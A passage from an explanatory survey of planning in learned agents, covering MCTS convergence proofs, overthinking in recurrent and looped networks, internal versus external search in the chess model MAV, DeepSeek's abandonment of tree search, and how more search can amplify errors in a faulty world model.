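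Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found a gap in the proof. It assumes that large deviations from the average become exponentially rare, which is unlikely to hold when the choices at one level depend on earlier results at the levels below. They proved convergence for a different bonus, proportional to

N(s)^(1/4) / N(s,a)^(1/2)

AlphaGo Zero's bonus also uses a power of the visit count instead of a logarithm. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the corrected proof covers environments without randomness, and other researchers extended it to those with randomness in 2025.

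Convergence can be extremely slow. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analyse a game in which the player can stop or go on at each of D moves. Stopping pays slightly less at each later move, but going on to the very end pays the most. The search sees rewards getting worse as it goes deeper, so it spends most of its simulations on stopping early. At a depth of 32, a version of UCT with a power-law bonus needs at least 2^1024 simulations, a number with 309 digits, to find the best path. Breadth-first search needs about 4 billion steps. (The paper gives the figure of 2^1024 for a depth of 25, but its formula yields that figure at 32.)

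*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* gives an example in which UCT goes through an enormous early phase of poor choices, despite the growing bonus behind its guarantee. AlphaZero's selection rule has a similar worst case if its prior rates both actions in the example equally. These worst-case bounds don't apply to a search that marks finished games and never revisits them.

A trained search policy lacks even this slow guarantee, because nothing forces it to retry neglected actions. If an action rarely helped during training, the policy may give it almost no probability, and a longer search will keep leaving it out. A network that combines the results can also fail in a long search, when its memory holds values unlike those in training. These failures don't always happen. D-TSN trained with 10 expansions and did slightly better with 50, although it combined its results with an ordinary maximum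 rather than a network.

### Thinking for longer than in training

Researchers have studied this problem most directly in "deep thinking" networks, which learn from correct solutions and apply the same block of layers to a puzzle repeatedly. Like DRC, these networks have no explicit world model, so their budget is measured in iterations rather than imagined steps. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) reported that networks trained on small mazes solved about half of a set of larger ones, and solved more with extra iterations.

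However, when run for too many iterations, such networks often lost answers they had already found. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this "overthinking" and made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, feeds the original maze back into the network at every iteration, so the maze is always available to it. The second, progressive training, runs the network for a random number of iterations, takes the result as a new starting point, and trains only the iterations that follow. This discourages the network from learning behaviour that works only at a particular iteration, such as the fifth.

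The improved network was trained on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 iterations. It then solved 97% of 59×59 mazes, compared with 83% without progressive training, and networks without recall failed at this size. It also solved 74% of 201×201 mazes, and most of its failures there had a single wrong pixel. In one test, the researchers replaced the network's memory after 50 iterations with its memory of a different maze. The network recovered and solved the original maze.

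Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested the same network on mazes that differed from its training mazes in other ways. With 3,000 iterations, it solved every maze they tried up to 99×99. But every training maze had started at a dead end, and when the start could have several exits, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. The network also failed on many mazes with loops, and running it for more than 30 iterations did not help.

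On mazes that start at a dead end, the network seems to have learned dead-end filling, which blocks off dead ends until only the route remains. Its output matched that method's on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including many that both got wrong. Dead-end filling cannot choose between two ways round a loop, however long it runs, so more iterations let the network apply its method to larger mazes but couldn't give it a better one. Training on some mazes with loops raised overall accuracy but made the networks worse at extrapolating to larger mazes.

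Researchers have recently asked the same question about looped transformers, which apply one transformer block repeatedly. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that a large model from 2025 stopped improving beyond the number of loops it had trained with. *ARLoop* (2026) describes language models trained with up to four loops and tested with up to eight. They did not improve after the fourth, even though the researchers had specially trained the parameters used only in the extra loops. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that some training runs on binary addition produced models that handled numbers much longer than those in training, while other runs of the same design produced models whose performance collapsed soon after the training length.

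Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, proved for a simplified model why extra loops can first help and then hurt. The model has to decide which points in a graph are connected. Each loop triples the distance over which information about connections spreads, but it also weakens that information slightly. After t loops, the remaining strength is

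γ^((3^t − 1)/2)

where training sets γ, usually just below 1. Suppose the information keeps 99% of its strength after three training loops. It then keeps about 75% after six loops, 43% after seven and 8% after eight, and eventually the model reports connections that don't exist. In one experiment, a model trained with three loops on paths of four points solved paths of 16 points with six loops and failed with fewer or more. Training with more loops widened the useful range.

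Other training choices also affect whether a looped model stays accurate when it runs for more loops than it did in training. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave looped transformers a table of transitions and a sequence of 32 actions, and trained them to predict the last state and output, which amounts to running a small world model. The transformers were always right at loop 32, where training had stopped, but only 61% of the time at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64. Checking the answer during training at one randomly chosen position in the sequence, instead of always the last, raised accuracy at loop 64 to 99.8%. Varying the number of training loops also helped, as it did in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026). An adaptation of Bansal and colleagues' progressive training did not help, and only one of its three runs learned the task.

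Zhou and colleagues also found that an answer can become readable before the rest of the network can use it. When they froze the network's memory for each position as soon as its answer became readable, accuracy on the last step fell from 100% to between 4% and 6%. Waiting four more loops avoided the loss. The same happened with a maze network trained to avoid overthinking, which solved none of 32 mazes with early freezing and all of them with a delay of four iterations. So a planner that saves computation by no longer working on part of a plan as soon as that part looks finished could spoil the rest.

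### Search inside and outside a language model

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built both kinds of search around one model. The model, MAV, is a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters that learned chess and three other board games from positions written as text, with values supplied by game engines. It predicts the legal moves, the position after a move and the chance of winning with each move, so it can serve as world model, value function and policy.

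In external search, a program runs MCTS with the PUCT rule and calls MAV to evaluate each new position. In internal search, MAV writes out the whole search as text in a single call. It learned to do this from minimax trees, which are scored as if each player picks the best available move. The trees were built with the help of engines such as Stockfish.

The table shows estimated chess ratings for external search. The ratings are on a scale for fast games, but the versions with search are too slow to play those games.

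| Player | Elo rating | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|
| MAV without search | 2923 | Not reported |
| MAV, 100 simulations | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| MAV, 500 simulations | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| MAV, 1,000 simulations | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| MAV, 2,000 simulations | 3209 | 729 seconds |
| Stockfish, level 19 | 3191 | 2 seconds |
| Stockfish, level 20 | 3474 | 2 seconds |

Adding search with 2,000 simulations raised MAV's rating by 286 Elo points, enough to score about 84% against MAV without search. This made MAV as strong as Stockfish at level 19, but MAV took 12 minutes per move and Stockfish took two seconds. The two programs presumably ran on different hardware. MAV probably examined fewer positions, since traditional engines can examine millions per move.

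MAV also played better with a larger internal search budget, up to trees four moves wide and two deep. In one position, its first choice was a weaker move, but it found the only winning move after writing out the search. However, Schultz and colleagues measured the internal budget in tokens and the external budget in simulations, and did not compare the two at equal computation. The prompt also set the width and depth of the tree, so the model had learned to carry out a search that people designed, but not to decide how much to search.

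Later studies of language agents come closer to comparing methods at equal computation. TreeFlex beat a vote among five ordinary attempts that made nearly as many document searches and reads, and Imagine-then-Plan beat an agent that spent similar computation without imagining any results. On competition mathematics, Policy-Guided Tree Search lost to a simple vote that used fewer tokens. None of these studies gave a fixed tree search the same computation as the learned planner.

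### Why did DeepSeek abandon tree search?

DeepSeek tried MCTS early in developing its reasoning model R1, then dropped it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the company's two reasons. First, a search over tokens has exponentially more possibilities than chess, and limiting how far each node can expand may trap the model in a mediocre solution. Second, the value model that guides the search was hard to train, so DeepSeek couldn't reproduce AlphaZero's cycle, in which the search and the network improve each other.

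*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why the value of a partial solution is hard to learn. In a long solution, the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial solution is a poor guide to the final result. DeepSeek instead used GRPO, which needs no value model. Chess positions don't have this problem, because their value depends only on the position and the play that follows.

This is one company's account of one attempt, and other designs avoid some of the obstacles. *DeepSearch* (2025) also builds MCTS into reinforcement learning, but each node adds 256 tokens instead of one, so a 16,384-token solution takes at most about 64 expansions. ASTRO checked the answers of completed solutions instead of using a value model. Both methods need problems whose answers a program can check. Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best on such problems, where studies commonly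 report gains of 10% to 40% over writing a single solution.

### How a larger search can make decisions worse

UCT's guarantee requires an accurate simulator. If the model is faulty, a search tends to pick plans whose value the model overestimates, and more search gives it more chances to find them.

Suppose one plan is worth 0.8 and the model predicts this correctly. All other plans are worth nothing, but the model wrongly gives each a value of 1 with probability 1%. The agent compares the good plan with several others and picks the one with the highest predicted value.

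| Other plans examined | Chance of picking a worthless plan | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.29 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01 |

An agent that examined no other plans would get 0.8 every time.

The same thing can happen when the simulator is exact but the value function is not. Shah and colleagues' bound on the error at the root, after n simulations, has the form

δ · ε₀ + (a term that shrinks as 1/√n)

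where ε₀ is the largest error in the values at the leaves and δ is a number below 1 that depends on the depth of the tree. If ε₀ is 0.5 and δ is 0.6, an error of up to 0.3 can remain however many simulations the search runs. A single badly overrated state is enough to make ε₀ large. This fits the collapse of breadth-first search in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, which happened even with a perfect simulator.

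Searching further can correct an overestimate of a state's value, because the search examines the states that follow. It can't correct a false transition in the world model this way, because every later prediction comes from the same model. In the D-TSN experiments, best-first search with a separately trained model got worse with a larger budget. MAV's playing strength, by contrast, rose with every increase in simulations. MAV predicted the next chess position correctly at least 99.6% of the time, even on random boards unlike those in real games. Its search also rejected any prediction it could not parse, though this doesn't catch wrong predictions in the correct format.

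I2A's learned aggregation gave it some protection from a poor model, though its designers tested it only with the model it had trained with.

### Will learned planners replace handcrafted ones?

Guez et al. (MCTSnet) and Chung et al. (Thinker) argue that learned planners will replace handcrafted ones as data and computation grow. In chess, learned position evaluation has already replaced handcrafted evaluation. PUCT uses the same few statistics however much data is available, whereas a trained network can learn to use other helpful information.

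The evidence for this argument is strongest at small search budgets. MCTSnet clearly beat MCTS with learned policy and value networks when both had 25 simulations per move. But people have since improved the handcrafted rules for small budgets, as in Gumbel MuZero, and neither MCTSnet nor Thinker was compared with it. In games, the results so far favour fixed search when there is more data and computation. MuZero Reanalyze far outscored Thinker on Atari with the same number of frames, although Thinker was still improving when training ended.

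Results from language models also support this argument. DeepSeek succeeded with reinforcement learning where tree search had failed, on a problem with no short list of possible actions and no reliable way to score a partial solution. But R1's base model had already been trained on a large amount of reasoning written by people, and probably some written by other models, so R1 did not learn to reason from rewards alone.

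Many learned planners also depend on fixed search for their training. MCTSnet, ASTRO and MAV's internal search all learned from the results of hand-designed searches. Thinker and DRC are better evidence that an agent can learn to plan without such searches, but their strongest results come from Sokoban.

The case for fixed search with learned parts is that training can improve the search while keeping its convergence guarantee. *Bootstrapping Monte Carlo Tree Search with an Imperfect Heuristic* (2012) argued that UCT still converges when it can also follow a policy of any quality, because it eventually learns whether that policy's suggestions are good. The proof follows the original UCT proof, so it probably has the same gap. A programmer can also change the rules or raise the budget without retraining the search procedure.

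The guarantee matters most when simulations are fast and the rules are exact, as in chess. It matters much less when each simulation calls a large language model and the search can run only a few dozen, because PUCT may then never try an action whose prior probability is too low.

Designers can also keep the search rule fixed and train the other parts to work with it. Most of D-TSN's gain came from training its model and value function inside the search, and little came from learning which state to expand.
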